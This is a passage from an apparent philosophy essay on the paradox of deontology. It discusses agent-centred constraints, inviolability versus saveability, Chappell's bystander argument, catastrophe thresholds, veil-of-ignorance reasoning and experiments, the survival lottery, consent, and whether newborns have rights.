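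Nozick's appeal to separate lives does not help here, since all four people are separate. Scheffler thought that because persons are distinct, the best outcome is roughly the one in which as many of them as possible carry out their plans as successfully as possible. If Agnes pushes Bernard, three people go on with their plans, and if she doesn't, only one does.

### Not being the one who kills

Deontologists often reply that each person has a special responsibility for what she herself does, an explanation that Chappell discusses in *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* (2021). Someone can think that three murders are worse than one and still refuse to commit one to prevent the three. According to Korsgaard's *The Reasons We Can Share* (1993), Nagel once gave an explanation of this sort, tracing constraints to a person's special relation to her own actions. On this account, it may be best,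 considering the world as a whole, that somebody should kill, yet better for a particular person not to be the one who does.

Nozick saw that the constraint against violating rights can be restated as a goal. Each person could give her own violations infinite negative weight, so that no number of violations by others could outweigh one of hers. He dismissed this restatement as a gimmick.

We can see what is wrong with it by changing the case. Suppose that Agnes sent the lorry herself and now regrets it. If she does nothing, she will have murdered three people, and if she pushes Bernard, she will have murdered one. *Consequentializing Constraints* distinguishes an outright restriction on killing from an aim of minimising one's own killings. In this case, that aim requires Agnes to push Bernard, yet it seems clear that she may not kill him to save the people she endangered. Treating each murder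 as infinitely bad doesn't help, since one murder and three would both come to infinity.

We could narrow her aim to not committing a murder now. That gives the right answer, but it is unclear why this moment should matter so much more to her than the moment when she released the brake. The explanation also seems somewhat self-absorbed. If Bernard asked why she had spared him and she replied that she wanted to keep her record clean, he might feel that her reason had little to do with him.

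Dufner calls such explanations agent-centred, and points out that philosophers usually classify Nozick's view as patient-centred because it starts from how others may treat a person. But a patient-centred view only gives Agnes a reason to prevent such treatment, and Walter is about to inflict it on three people. Dufner concludes that the view might well imply that she should save the larger number.

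Steuwer, in *Constraints, You, and Your Victims*, looks instead at the relation between an agent and each person she might wrong. He thinks this explains why she may not violate one person's rights even to minimise her own violations. In the changed case, we could say that Agnes owes it to Bernard not to kill him and owed the same to each of the three. She must do everything she can to stop the lorry, but Bernard had no part in what she did to the others, and she can't put it right at his expense. This puts Bernard back into the explanation. Scheffler could still ask why her duty to him should count for more than her duties to three people. The answer would have to be that each person can claim only that she not kill him, and nobody can claim that she keep the number of her victims low. That is plausible, but it is most of what a defender of constraints wanted to establish.

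### Inviolability as a status

Frances Kamm argued that if Agnes were permitted to kill Bernard, others could permissibly kill any one of us in similar circumstances. We would all be less inviolable, including the three people Agnes saves. If she may not kill him, more people will die, but everyone involved has a higher standing. Nagel later defended a similar view.

Inviolability in this sense concerns what others may do to a person, not what happens to her. Walter doesn't lower the status of the three by murdering them, because he isn't permitted to murder them. Nor could Agnes raise anyone's status by pushing Bernard. Kamm and Nagel can therefore answer Scheffler that status is not something to produce more of. Our status would be the same in a peaceful country where no one ever faced Agnes's choice.

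But the difference in status is smaller than it may sound. Even if Agnes may push Bernard, nobody may kill him for money or for fun. He may be killed only when his death would prevent more killings.

Shelly Kagan replied that permitting such killings would also give people a kind of status. If Agnes may kill Bernard to save the three, then each of the three is worth saving even if it means killing him. Kagan called this status saveability, and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen raised a similar objection. Suppose we may kill one person only if doing so prevents some minimum number of murders. If the minimum is 2, any of us may be killed to save two others, so we are easy to violate but highly saveable. Raising it to a million makes us much harder to violate, but then others must let 999,999 of us die rather than kill one. Raising the minimum always increases our inviolability and reduces our saveability,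 so Kamm and Nagel need to show that inviolability matters more.

Kamm's answer was, roughly, that a being whom others may sacrifice is a less important kind of being, so it matters less whether anyone saves it. But Kagan could say the same about a being whom others must leave to die. Inviolability leaves each person in charge of what others do to her, whereas her saveability may require others to die. Someone who already thinks that we respect people by honouring their wishes will therefore rank inviolability above saveability, but a utilitarian has no reason to accept that ranking.

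The argument is also peculiar in form, since its conclusion that we have a certain right rests on the claim that it would be better for us all if we did. Nobody would argue that we are immortal because it would be better for us all if we were. Nagel acknowledged the oddity but thought that such an argument might still work in ethics. In *On Defending Deontology*, McNaughton and Rawling reject basing constraints on a value of this kind. They follow W. D. Ross in holding that what is right does not depend on what is good. On their view, Agnes must not push Bernard because it would be wrong, and we shouldn't expect to find something valuable that the prohibition secures. They avoid Kagan's objection, but they also decline to give the rationale Scheffler asked for.

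### Relating to people instead of producing outcomes

Korsgaard thinks philosophers who reject utilitarianism still accept its mistaken assumption that "the business of morality is to bring something about". She includes those who speak of side constraints, because the phrase suggests that morality is basically about achieving ends and that rights merely limit how we may do so. She thinks morality is about how we should relate to one another, and that the basic moral situation is one in which people have to do something together and look for reasons they can share.

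If Korsgaard is right, Scheffler's question depends on the assumption that the aim of morality is to keep the number of violations low, which a believer in rights can deny. Korsgaard also doubts that there is any total to improve. My happiness is good for me and yours is good for you, but she says that "the sum of these two values is not good for anyone". Her view is less extreme than Nozick's claim that no balancing takes place across lives. She allows that one person's suffering can give everyone a reason to act, because it is bad for the person who suffers, and denies only that the sum has a further value.

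But Agnes also stands in a relation to the three people. If she could stop the lorry by pulling a lever but walked away, she would treat them very badly. So they have some claim to her help, and we still need to know why Bernard's claim comes first.

Korsgaard's picture suggests an answer. Agnes could ask Bernard to step in front of the lorry, and if he agreed, they would be saving the three together. If she pushes him after he refuses, she acts on a reason he has rejected, in a matter that is his to decide. If she lets him be, she can tell the three that she did everything she could for them short of taking someone else's life. I find this more convincing than the other answers because it doesn't depend on Agnes's record or on ranking two kinds of status. But it doesn't prove that the three must accept what she tells them. They could reply that she has to justify herself to them too, and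 that there are three of them.

### What should a bystander hope for?

Suppose Olga is watching from a window, too far away to intervene. If constraints exist only because each person must avoid killing, Olga has no reason to hope that Agnes leaves Bernard alone. Olga won't have killed anyone either way, and three deaths are worse than one.

Kieran Setiya argued against this in his 2018 article *Must Consequentialists Kill?* He thinks that when you should not harm one person to benefit others, you should generally not want others to do it either. So Olga should hope that Agnes does not push. Setiya explains how Olga could prefer more deaths by taking the events in order. Once the three will die unless someone kills an innocent person to save them, he thinks things are already as bad as if they were certain to die. "Ethically speaking, the damage has been done," he writes, and if Agnes then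 pushes Bernard, she adds another wrong.

Chappell first objected, in *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* (2017), that the badness would multiply. If killing one person to prevent five murders is worse than five murders, then killing one person to prevent five killings of that kind must be worse than 25 murders, and so on without limit. A reader replied that Setiya need only count the new killing as one more wrong, which makes it about as bad as six murders in all, and Chappell granted that he had probably missed something. But he thought Setiya still seemed to leave out the very good fact that the five survive.

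Chappell built a stronger argument on this point, first in *The Cost of Constraints* (2021) and then in the finished version, *Preference and Prevention*, which the journal Free & Equal (2025) announced that June. In his example, five murderers are each about to kill a different innocent person, and someone he calls Protagonist could prevent all five murders by killing a sixth innocent person.

| Outcome | What Protagonist does | People murdered |
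|---|---|---|
| Five Killings | Nothing | 5 |
| One Killing to Prevent Five | Kills one and saves the five | 1 |
| Failed Prevention | Kills one but fails to save the five | 6 |
| Six Killings | Kills one for fun | 6 |

Suppose that a neutral bystander prefers Five Killings to One Killing to Prevent Five, as Setiya recommends. Chappell argues as follows.

1. Once Protagonist has killed the sixth person, the bystander should care enormously whether the rescue succeeds. Five more murders depend on it, so she should prefer success to failure much more strongly than she would prefer that one ordinary murder not happen.
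2. Failed Prevention is no worse than Six Killings. The same people die, and Protagonist at least meant well.
3. She prefers Five Killings to a successful rescue, so she must prefer it to Six Killings by even more than she prefers success to failure.
4. But Five Killings and Six Killings differ by only one ordinary murder.

Suppose each ordinary murder counts as −1, so that Five Killings is worth −5 and Six Killings −6. The successful rescue has to be worth less than −5, and Failed Prevention cannot be worth less than −6. Success is therefore better than failure by less than 1, even though failure involves five more murders, so the bystander would be treating five people's lives as worth less than one person's.

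In *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it*, his summary of the published article, Chappell says that the contradiction arises even if we only permit bystanders to prefer Five Killings. He calls the view that bystanders should want others to respect constraints "robust" deontology. The alternative is "quiet" deontology, on which constraints apply only to the person acting and everyone else may hope for the better outcome.

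A defender of the robust view might say that what we should hope for depends on what can still happen. Before Protagonist acts, the bystander hopes that he will refrain. Afterwards the killing can't be undone, and she can wholeheartedly hope that the rescue succeeds. People do naturally react this way. But Chappell (2026), in *Replacing Unfortunate Norms*, describes a case in which everything is already over. You wake up to a headline announcing that someone has really faced the choice in Footbridge, and before reading on, you ask yourself which outcome you hope for. Chappell thinks a decent person would hope that the one died and the five lived. If that is right, defenders can't save the robust view by appealing to timing. Setiya's followers will hope for the opposite, but they then have to explain why news of five deaths is better than news of one.

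Quiet deontology is therefore probably the better option for someone who believes in constraints. It may also be common. In *Deontologists Shouldn't Vote*, Chappell reports that one leading journal rejected his paper on the grounds that every contemporary deontologist obviously held the quiet view.

Chappell thinks this option has the embarrassing consequence that nobody should want anyone else to obey morality successfully. If the quiet deontologist is right, she should be pleased when a consequentialist is in charge of a dangerous situation, and hope that consequentialists win the public argument. Chappell concludes that either consequentialism is true or morality is "lamentable", and that if morality is lamentable, we have reason to teach people different norms. When the blogger Bentham's Bulldog objected that we cannot change the moral law, Chappell answered that we can still change which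 norms people learn to follow.

One reader of his summary replied that this goes too far. A quiet deontologist may believe that cases like Footbridge hardly ever occur, and that people who think they have found one are usually mistaken. That belief would give her good reason to want her neighbours to respect rights without calculating. Chappell broadly agreed, but doubted that the point extends to public policy.

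It is also not so odd to hope that someone will do what he ought not to do. A newspaper reader may hope that a lawyer reveals a client's secret so that the truth comes out, and still think the lawyer is bound to keep it. The lawyer's duty is to the client, and the reader has made the client no promise. Similarly, Bernard's claim is against anyone who might push him. Nozick's constraints apply to actions, and Olga does nothing to Bernard by hoping. Chappell asks why her attitudes should not have to respect Bernard's dignity as well. Perhaps they should to some extent, and she ought to be horrified if Agnes pushes him, but she can also be relieved that the other three are alive.

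### Catastrophe

Suppose Walter's lorry carries a bomb that will kill a million people. Many who would forbid Agnes to push Bernard for the sake of three people will hesitate to forbid it here. In a footnote, Nozick sets aside such cases of "catastrophic moral horror", along with the question of what a theory would look like if its constraints could be overridden.

An absolutist says that Agnes still may not push him. Cook (2017) writes that perhaps the most common and forceful complaint against absolutists is that they would allow preventable catastrophes, and notes that some absolutists accept this implication. Moderate deontologists hold that a constraint is overridden above some threshold. The philosopher Christa Johnson describes them as forbidding a killing like the one in Transplant but allowing a character called Janik to kill an innocent bystander to save millions.

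It is hard to say where the threshold lies. If it is 1,000 lives, Agnes may not push Bernard to save 999 people, but one more person in the lorry's path would turn a murder into a permissible rescue. A moderate can reply that the boundary is vague, like the boundary between a few grains of sand and a heap. But the legal philosopher Larry Alexander pointed out that if 999 people are in danger, it seems somebody could drag one more into the lorry's path so that Agnes could permissibly kill Bernard to save all 1,000. To block this, moderates would have to avoid counting anyone who was put in danger to reach the threshold.

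Huemer (2009), in *A Paradox for Weak Deontology*, raises a puzzle about constraints that are not absolute. He argues that two acts can each be wrong although doing both is permissible. Suppose that Kofi and Lars are both in severe pain. One switch reduces Kofi's pain by 3 units and increases Lars's by 2. Another reduces Lars's pain by 3 units and increases Kofi's by 2. Pressing either switch harms one man for the slightly greater benefit of the other, which a deontologist forbids. Pressing both leaves each man with 1 unit less pain. Huemer thinks that consequentialists have the most natural solution, since they count each press as an improvement. A deontologist can answer that pressing the first switch is wrong only if the second press does not follow, because the second press compensates the man harmed by the first. An absolutist who forbids each press whatever follows must leave both men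 in more pain than necessary.

Moderates also have to explain why the number of people saved matters at a million if it doesn't matter at three. The obvious explanation is that it always matters. Agnes has a reason to save the three and a stronger reason to save a million, and Bernard's claim outweighs only the first. This is coherent, but it weighs Bernard's claim against other people's lives, which Nozick said we cannot do.

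Nozick has another reason to be wary of thresholds. He asks us to imagine borrowing a tool on condition that we do not use it in a certain way unless the gain exceeds a specified amount. Even with that condition, he says, it is still a tool. By the same reasoning, if Agnes may use Bernard's body to stop the lorry once enough lives depend on it, Bernard would seem to be a tool that she may use on very strict terms.

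A moderate can reply that the comparison leaves out what Agnes owes Bernard afterwards. Someone who borrows a tool and keeps to the terms of the loan has nothing to apologise for. If Agnes kills Bernard to save a million people, she owes his family an explanation and whatever compensation they will accept, much as Thomson thought we owe something to the owner of a drug we take from a locked box. On this view, Bernard's right still counts when it is outweighed. But this makes him inviolable only up to a point, whereas Nozick wrote without qualification that "Individuals are inviolable."

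## Would everyone agree in advance to a rule that might sacrifice them?

When the surgeon in Transplant asks the young man for his organs, the young man already knows that he is the healthy one. He might have answered differently a year earlier. Suppose six friends learn that five of them will soon need organs and the sixth will stay healthy, but nobody can tell which one. If surgeons never kill healthy people, each friend has a 5 in 6 chance of dying. If surgeons follow a rule of killing the healthy one to save the others, each has a 1 in 6 chance. If survivors live another 40 years, the rule raises each friend's expected years of life from about 7 to about 33. So every friend, including the one who will be killed, has a selfish reason to want the rule.

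This gives utilitarians another answer to Nozick's complaint that the sacrificed person gets nothing in return. A note in *The Separateness of Persons Objection* suggests that although nobody compensates the victim at the time, everyone should be willing to agree to utilitarian trade-offs beforehand, because they give each person the best prospects. The rule did benefit the healthy friend, since for a year it gave him a much better chance of living than he would have had without it.

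### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Harsanyi based an argument for utilitarianism on this kind of choice. He imagined someone who knows how well off everybody would be under each social arrangement, and who has an equal chance of being any of them. If there are n people, with welfare u₁, u₂ and so on up to uₙ, her expected welfare is

(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

Harsanyi imagines a rational, selfish person choosing between social arrangements without knowing whose position they will occupy. If they have an equal chance of being anyone, their expected welfare is the average welfare, so they will pick the arrangement that makes the average highest. If the number of people is fixed, that arrangement also has the highest total. R. M. Hare's critical thinker instead occupies everyone's position in turn.

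Rawls also thought that people should choose the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides facts such as their class, sex and talents. But he denied that they would choose utilitarianism. Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, call Harsanyi's veil thin and Rawls's thick. Behind the thick veil, people know so little that they have no basis for assuming they are equally likely to end up in any position. Rawls thought they would then follow the maximin rule and choose the arrangement that is best for whoever is worst off. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* attributes this caution to cognitive biases, including pessimism and a dislike of ambiguous risks.

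Harsanyi thought the maximin rule absurd. In his example, you have a tedious job in New York and someone offers you a much better one in Chicago, but you would have to fly there. The worst possible result of accepting is a plane crash, so under maximin you should stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is. Rawls could answer that he never meant the rule for everyday decisions. He thought it suited a choice that people make once, for a whole society, when some outcomes would be intolerable and they can guarantee themselves a decent minimum.

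*Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity* (Daskal 2015) traces the dispute to the continuity axiom, an assumption in Harsanyi's decision theory. Suppose you prefer being rich to having a modest income, and a modest income to being a slave. The axiom implies that if the chance of slavery is small enough, you should give up a guaranteed modest income for a gamble between wealth and slavery. Someone may reasonably refuse to risk her basic freedom for more money, even though the axiom seems harmless in everyday cases, as when we risk death by crossing a road to buy a newspaper.

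Maximin does not help the young man, though. The worst position is death whether or not the surgeons have their rule, so the two arrangements tie. If we break the tie by comparing the second-worst positions, the rule wins, because the second-worst-off person lives with it and dies without it. In Rawls's theory, the young man's protection would have to come from the principle of equal basic liberties, which Rawls ranked above any economic gain. He later said these liberties include freedom from "physical assault and dismemberment". But the six friends are comparing this freedom with a better chance of staying alive, not with money, and they could reasonably ask why it should come first.

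Otsuka (2025) argues in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* that Rawls, who defends maximin, and his utilitarian opponents, who would maximise the average, both overlook the importance of whether particular people are better or worse off than they could have been. If the surgeon operates, the young man has this kind of complaint, because he would have lived if she had let him go home. But the five would have the same kind of complaint if she didn't operate, since each could have been saved.

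### The survival lottery

The philosopher John Harris turned the six friends' choice into a public policy in *The Survival Lottery* (1975). Everyone receives a number. Whenever doctors could save two or more patients with transplants but have no organs from people who have died naturally, a computer picks a healthy person at random. The doctors then kill that person and share out the organs. Harris would not let the lottery save patients who had brought their illness on themselves.

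Harris has two dying patients argue for the lottery. They ask why their doctors should prefer one healthy person's life to both of theirs, and they do not accept that letting them die is more innocent than killing someone. Harris thought people might get used to the lottery, as they have got used to the risk of dying on the roads. Peter Singer objected, on utilitarian grounds, that the lottery would weaken people's reasons to look after their health.

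The simple arithmetic that led the six friends to agree also does not apply to the lottery, because real people do not face equal risks. Suppose that in a country of a million people, 500 die each year because they cannot get an organ, and the lottery would save them all by killing 100. The average risk would fall from 500 to 100 in a million. But Ines, who is 25 and in excellent health, has only a 20 in a million risk of dying this year because she cannot get an organ, so the lottery would make her risk five times as high.

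Ines might still come out ahead over her whole life, since she will be more likely to need an organ when she is older. If her family's medical history suggests otherwise, she has no selfish reason to vote for the scheme. She knows her age and medical history, and her actual wish is to stay out, whatever she would choose without that knowledge. She may also dread being killed by a doctor much more than dying of an illness, a difference that a count of deaths leaves out.

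### Signing up and backing out

Suppose the six friends do face equal risks, and all sign an agreement to follow the rule. A year later, tests show that Ivo is the healthy one. If he goes to the hospital willingly, he is in the same position as the sailor who stayed to close the valve, and the surgeon does not wrong him. If he has changed his mind, we have to decide whether his signature still counts.

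Nozick thought a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery, so he could hardly object to their signing away the right to refuse an operation. On this view, the surgeon may kill Ivo while he begs her to stop. Mill would not have enforced such a contract. Hospitals also let kidney donors change their minds at any time before the operation.

But if the friends may back out, their agreement loses much of its value. Each friend's chance of dying rises to 1 in 2 if the healthy one backs out half the time, and returns to 5 in 6 if the healthy one always does. So each has good reason, when signing, to want the agreement to be binding. Rawls thought that people should not agree to principles they could not expect to keep if things turned out badly for them. Ivo can't sign in good faith if he knows that he would back out.

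Ivo treats his friends badly if he accepts the protection of the agreement for a year and then refuses to do his part, but it doesn't follow that they may cut him open. When a singer breaks a contract, a court may make her pay damages, but it will not force her to sing. Damages would not keep Ivo's friends alive, so his refusal is much worse than the singer's, but cutting him open is also much worse than forcing someone to sing.

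People who think respect means honouring wishes can disagree about Ivo. Some will say that his authority over his body includes the power to bind himself, so his friends may hold him to what he signed. Others will say that he keeps this authority as long as he lives, so he can withdraw his permission at any time. The second view seems more plausible for something as intimate and irreversible as this, although it leaves the friends unable to make an agreement that all of them want.

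The young man in Transplant never explicitly agreed to a rule that might sacrifice him, and by coming in for a check-up he agreed only to a check-up. Somebody might claim that he agreed tacitly by living in a society whose hospitals he was happy to use, but Nozick joked that tacit consent "isn't worth the paper it's not written on".

We might instead say that he would have agreed if someone had asked him before he knew that he was healthy. Ronald Dworkin explained what is wrong with relying on such hypothetical consent. He argued that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose that on Monday I don't know what my painting is worth, and would have sold it to you for $100 if you had offered. On Tuesday I discover that it is valuable. The fact that I would have accepted on Monday doesn't entitle you to make me sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

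Hypothetical consent does matter in some cases. Doctors operate on an unconscious accident victim partly because she would almost certainly agree. But they have to ask her once she wakes up, and the young man is already awake and has said no.

Rawls did not think a hypothetical agreement binds anyone the way a signature does. He called the choice behind the veil the original position and described it as a "device of representation". The philosopher Samuel Freeman says its purpose is to bring out the reasons behind our convictions about justice, not to impose new obligations on us. Paulo and Pölzler (2020) quote both in *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments*, and think the veil can also provide evidence for a moral judgement.

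A utilitarian can use the veil in either of these ways without pretending that the young man consented, but then she can no longer say that she is respecting his wishes. She is repeating the argument she made without the veil, that impartial concern for six people favours saving five of them. The young man's complaint also depends on the heart being his, and the veil hides whose heart it is.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick thought we can recognize that some ways of treating people are disrespectful without appealing to any actual or hypothetical agreement. He therefore did not need a veil of ignorance. In his theory, people have rights before they make any contract. Although the six friends can give up their rights by signing, an imaginary chooser who does not know which body is hers cannot give up anyone's rights for them.

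### Parfit's consent principle

Parfit connected respect with consent in another way in *On What Matters* (2011). He started from Kant's remark that the victim of a lying promise cannot possibly agree to how the liar treats him. Parfit developed this into the principle that it is wrong to treat people in any way to which they could not rationally consent, if they knew the relevant facts and had the power to decide. We then ask what the young man would have good enough reason to accept, rather than what he said or would have said.

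Parfit believed that we often have sufficient reason to do either what is best for ourselves or what is best for everyone overall, even if it is worse for us. So the young man could rationally refuse to die, because he would lose 40 years of life, but he could also rationally agree, because five people would live. Since he could rationally consent, killing him would not violate the principle.

The principle may even condemn sparing the young man. Each of the five patients would have to consent to dying so that he, a stranger, could live, which is neither best for that patient nor best for the six overall. A patient might have sufficient reason to consent if killing the young man would be wrong, since a decent person may not want to be saved by a murder. But then we must know that the killing is wrong before we can apply the principle.

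Parfit did not claim that every act that passes this test is permissible. He allowed that we may wrong people by acting without their actual consent, even if they could rationally have given it. Sleeper shows why this qualification is needed, since a patient could rationally agree to let a medical student examine her, as many patients do, but the student never asked.

### Six suitcases

Caspar Hare (2016), in *Should we wish well to all?*, defends acting on people's prospects without claiming that anyone has agreed to anything. Some moral theories, including those with constraints against killing, sometimes forbid doing what is best for everyone in expectation. Hare thinks these theories are mistaken.

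He discussed similar cases in his book *The Limits of Kindness*. In one, you will save somebody in three hours if you row left, and somebody else in two and a half if you row right. If you knew which side Andy was on and which side Ben was on, you might have no preference, because half an hour is trivial compared with the question of who lives. If you have no idea who is where, rowing right is better for each of them as far as you can tell, so you should row right.

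The blog Fake Noûs applies this kind of reasoning to killing. A trolley is heading towards five people in suitcases on a track, and a sixth person is in a suitcase on a bridge above. If you push the suitcase off the bridge, the person in it will die and the other five will live. You don't know who is in which suitcase. The argument for pushing uses Caspar Hare's idea about individuals and groups.

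1. One of the six is Ana. As far as you know, she is equally likely to be in any of the suitcases, so pushing raises her chance of living from 1 in 6 to 5 in 6.
2. If you were dealing only with Ana, it would be fine to do something that improved her chances this much, even though it might kill her. Doctors do this when they perform a risky operation on an unconscious patient.
3. The same is true of each of the other five.
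4. Pushing the suitcase amounts to doing this for all six people at once, so it is fine to push.

Fake Noûs then claims that if you should push the suitcase, you should also push the person in the ordinary case, where you can see who is on the bridge. If that were false, opening the top suitcase could make it wrong to save the five. All six people would then want you to keep it shut, and it would be strange if a rescuer had to avoid finding out whom she is about to kill.

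Timing makes this harder for someone who accepts the push but not the killing of a known person. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* describes a case with three suitcases and a lever. At noon nobody knows who is where, but everyone will have looked out by one o'clock, and the trolley arrives at a quarter past. Suppose you pull the lever at noon because, as far as you know, this is best for each of the three. If you can still reverse it at one, when you see who will die, you may think you have to. If you foresee this and leave the lever alone at noon, you are refusing to do what all three would want.

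A follower of Nozick can reply that the permission of the people in the suitcases matters, not how much the rescuer knows. If all six agreed before they climbed in, and nobody has withdrawn, pushing violates no one's rights, whether or not the rescuer looks inside. If nobody agreed, the rescuer had only a good guess about what each of them would say. Once she sees Ana in the top suitcase, she can no longer assume that Ana would say yes.

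Step 2 also assumes that nobody has refused. If Ana had told her doctors never to operate, her improved chances would not justify operating, any more than the extra 40 years do in Refusal. Caspar Hare's argument is persuasive for people whose wishes we don't know and can't discover in time, but we know what the young man wants.

Contractualists, who hold roughly that we must be able to justify what we do to each person it affects, have a different reply. Suppose that a disease will kill 1,000 of a country's million children, and a vaccine will prevent this but kill ten others, whom nobody can identify beforehand. Each child's risk falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, so the government can justify the vaccine to every one of them. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends judging risks by each person's prospects in this way. But he adds that when a policy has several stages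 at which people act, we must be able to justify each stage to everyone at the time.

The vaccine passes this test because each injection improves the prospects of the child who receives it. The survival lottery fails because, by the time a doctor operates, she knows whose number the computer has drawn, and killing him does not improve his prospects. So the fact that the lottery once improved them does not justify killing him.

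This explains well why we may vaccinate but not hold the lottery. It is a weaker objection to pushing the suitcase, which is a single act done in ignorance. A machine that both drew the number and killed the person would also raise a problem, since nobody would have to act after the draw. If the test then allowed the lottery, it would give too much weight to whether a doctor does the killing.

Some contractualists judge risks by their results instead. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* argues that we owe justification to actual individuals, so the standpoint of someone we know to exist takes priority over one that may turn out to be nobody's. This might explain why people will spend more to rescue one trapped miner than to prevent several accidents next year. But judging by results could forbid too much, including air travel, because aeroplanes occasionally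 crash onto houses, and a person killed this way loses far more than any passenger would have lost by taking the train. *The Luckless and the Doomed* defends this approach as viable but looks for a way to stop it from ruling out ordinary, useful activities.

### Experiments behind the veil

In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) ran seven experiments with 6,261 participants to test whether imagining oneself behind a veil changes people's moral judgements. They preregistered four of the experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data. In one experiment, some participants first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six people in Footbridge, and said what they would want for themselves. When they then judged the ordinary version, they were more likely to approve of pushing the man than participants who had judged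 it straight away.

The exercise had a similar effect in other cases. *How to trick your mind into making fair decisions* (Suttie, 2019) describes a case in which taking a patient off oxygen would save nine earthquake victims. In another, participants chose where to send a real $200, which could cure two people of blindness in India or one in the United States. Those who had imagined themselves behind the veil chose the Indian charity more often.

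Huang and colleagues tested whether the exercise only gets people to think about numbers. They asked 735 people about a self-driving car that could save nine pedestrians by killing its passenger. One group imagined a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger, and the other a 9 in 10 chance. Both groups had to think about probabilities and other people's positions, but only the first imagined an equal chance of being each person. That group gave more utilitarian answers afterwards.

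Bruno and colleagues report an objection to this design. Someone with a 9 in 10 chance of being a pedestrian will, out of self-interest, want the car to save the pedestrians. Harsanyi would accept that motive, since his argument relies on self-interest when people have an equal chance of being each person. In a later experiment by other researchers, participants had an even chance of being the passenger or a pedestrian, and the veil still made them more utilitarian.

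During the COVID-19 pandemic, two preregistered experiments used the same method to study a shortage of ventilators. In the scenario, a 65-year-old arrives at a hospital just before a 25-year-old. Only one ventilator is left, and whoever gets it will live to 80. Participants said whether the doctor may give it to the younger patient. The second experiment repeated the first with a larger sample. Both results exclude people who misunderstood the questions.

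| Experiment | Participants | Approved without the veil exercise | Approved after the veil exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 414 | 53.2% | 65.8% |
| Repeat | 1,256 | 53.0% | 61.2% |

The effect was about 13 percentage points in the first experiment and 8 in the repeat. It was largest among participants aged 60 or over, only a third of whom approved without the exercise. The veil seems to have made them less inclined to favour people of their own age, which is an advantage when a hospital has to share out ventilators. But the doctor in these experiments does not kill the older patient or use his body, so we can learn little about Transplant from them.

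Their most interesting result here is a gap between what people wanted and what they approved of. In the repeat, 77.4% of those who did the exercise said they would want the doctor to choose the younger patient if they did not know which patient they were. Only 61.2% then said this choice was morally acceptable in the ordinary case. So at least 16% must have wanted the doctor to do something for their own sake that they did not then call acceptable.

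People behind a veil do not always favour the highest total either. Paulo and Pölzler describe experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, in which groups discussed how to distribute income before knowing their own share. Most groups chose the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum, and none chose Rawls's principle of making the worst-off as well off as possible. These experiments hid only people's incomes, so they were a poor test of Rawls's veil, which hides much more. Bruno and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of veil in two studies, the first with a final sample of 239 Italians. The veil's effect on moral judgement seemed to depend on the order in which participants learned the facts.

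PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023) reports five experiments on how an AI system should help the members of a group. Participants who chose a principle from behind the veil often mentioned fairness, and they were more likely than others to endorse their choice on later reflection. This gives some support to the idea that people will stand by a rule after they find out how it affects them, although the participants were playing a game and Ivo would have to stand by a rule that was about to kill him.

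## What does respect require for those who cannot choose?

The young man in Transplant could say no when the surgeon asked for his organs. Now suppose she has five sick babies to save, and the only matching organs belong to a healthy two-day-old orphan with no relatives. If she kills him, the five will live, and each of the six has about 80 years of life to gain or lose. In this case, Newborn, nearly everyone would say she must not operate, and many would find killing the baby even more repugnant than killing the young man.

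This is awkward for anyone who thinks that respecting people means honouring their wishes.

1. The surgeon wrongs the young man because she overrides his choice about something that is his to decide.
2. A newborn has made no such choices and cannot make any.
3. So if she kills the newborn, she overrides no choice of his.
4. So either she does not wrong him, or she wrongs him for some other reason.

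If there is some other reason, it may apply to the young man too, and his refusal may matter less than it seemed to.

Pointing out that the baby has not consented either does not explain why the surgeon may not use him. A ban on using people without their consent would cover him, and it would still let a doctor repair his heart, since she would not be using him for anyone else. But neither a cow nor a tomato plant has consented to being eaten, so we have to explain why the surgeon needs permission from a being who cannot give it. The ban is also too strict, because for such a being "not without consent" means "never". If a drop of the baby's blood would save another child, a nurse may surely take it. He cannot consent to the needle or the knife, but they differ in their effect on his welfare, since he loses almost nothing by the needle and everything by the knife.

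Most of us seem to treat babies by a rule like the one for honouring welfare, under which no one may be left worse off for the sake of others. We give them medicine they hate because it is good for them, and we do not cut them up for other people. The rule needs an exception for trivial losses like the drop of blood, but it fits babies much better than it fitted the sailor who volunteered.

### Choices or interests

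Legal philosophers have long disagreed about what rights protect, and babies are central to the dispute. On the will theory, whose best-known defender is H. L. A. Hart, a right protects a choice. If you owe me £50, I can insist on the money or let you off, and my right consists in this control over your duty. Babies control nobody's duties, so on this theory they have no rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* notes that the theory also excludes people who are comatose or severely mentally disabled.

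On the interest theory, a right protects some part of a person's good. In Joseph Raz's version, from an essay reprinted in *Rights*, someone has a right when an aspect of her well-being is a reason to hold that another person has a duty. A baby's well-being can be such a reason as easily as an adult's.

Neil MacCormick, whose 1976 paper on children's rights is in the same collection, thought that children show the will theory to be false. He starts from the claim that every child has a right to be nurtured, cared for and, if possible, loved. Will theorists usually answer that somebody else can make choices on the child's behalf. That person is usually a parent, but the parent is also the one who owes the duty to nurture the child, and it would be absurd if he could release himself from it in the child's name. Nobody else may release him either. When a court places a neglected child with foster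 parents, it finds someone else to do what her parents failed to do, and it may punish them as well, but it does not waive their duty.

A will theorist can also say that we ought to care for children although they have no right to it. According to notes on Hart from Pomona College, he held that we have duties not to mistreat babies and that talk of their rights adds nothing. MacCormick thinks it adds a good deal. A farmer who wants fat turkeys for Christmas ought to feed them well, but it would be odd to conclude that the turkeys have a right to be well fed. Similarly, someone might argue that we ought to look after children because neglected ones grow up to cost the taxpayer money. That could be a reason to do it, but it could not show that children have a right to care, because it treats their well-being as a means to something else. MacCormick says the same of the argument that caring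 for children maximises general utility.

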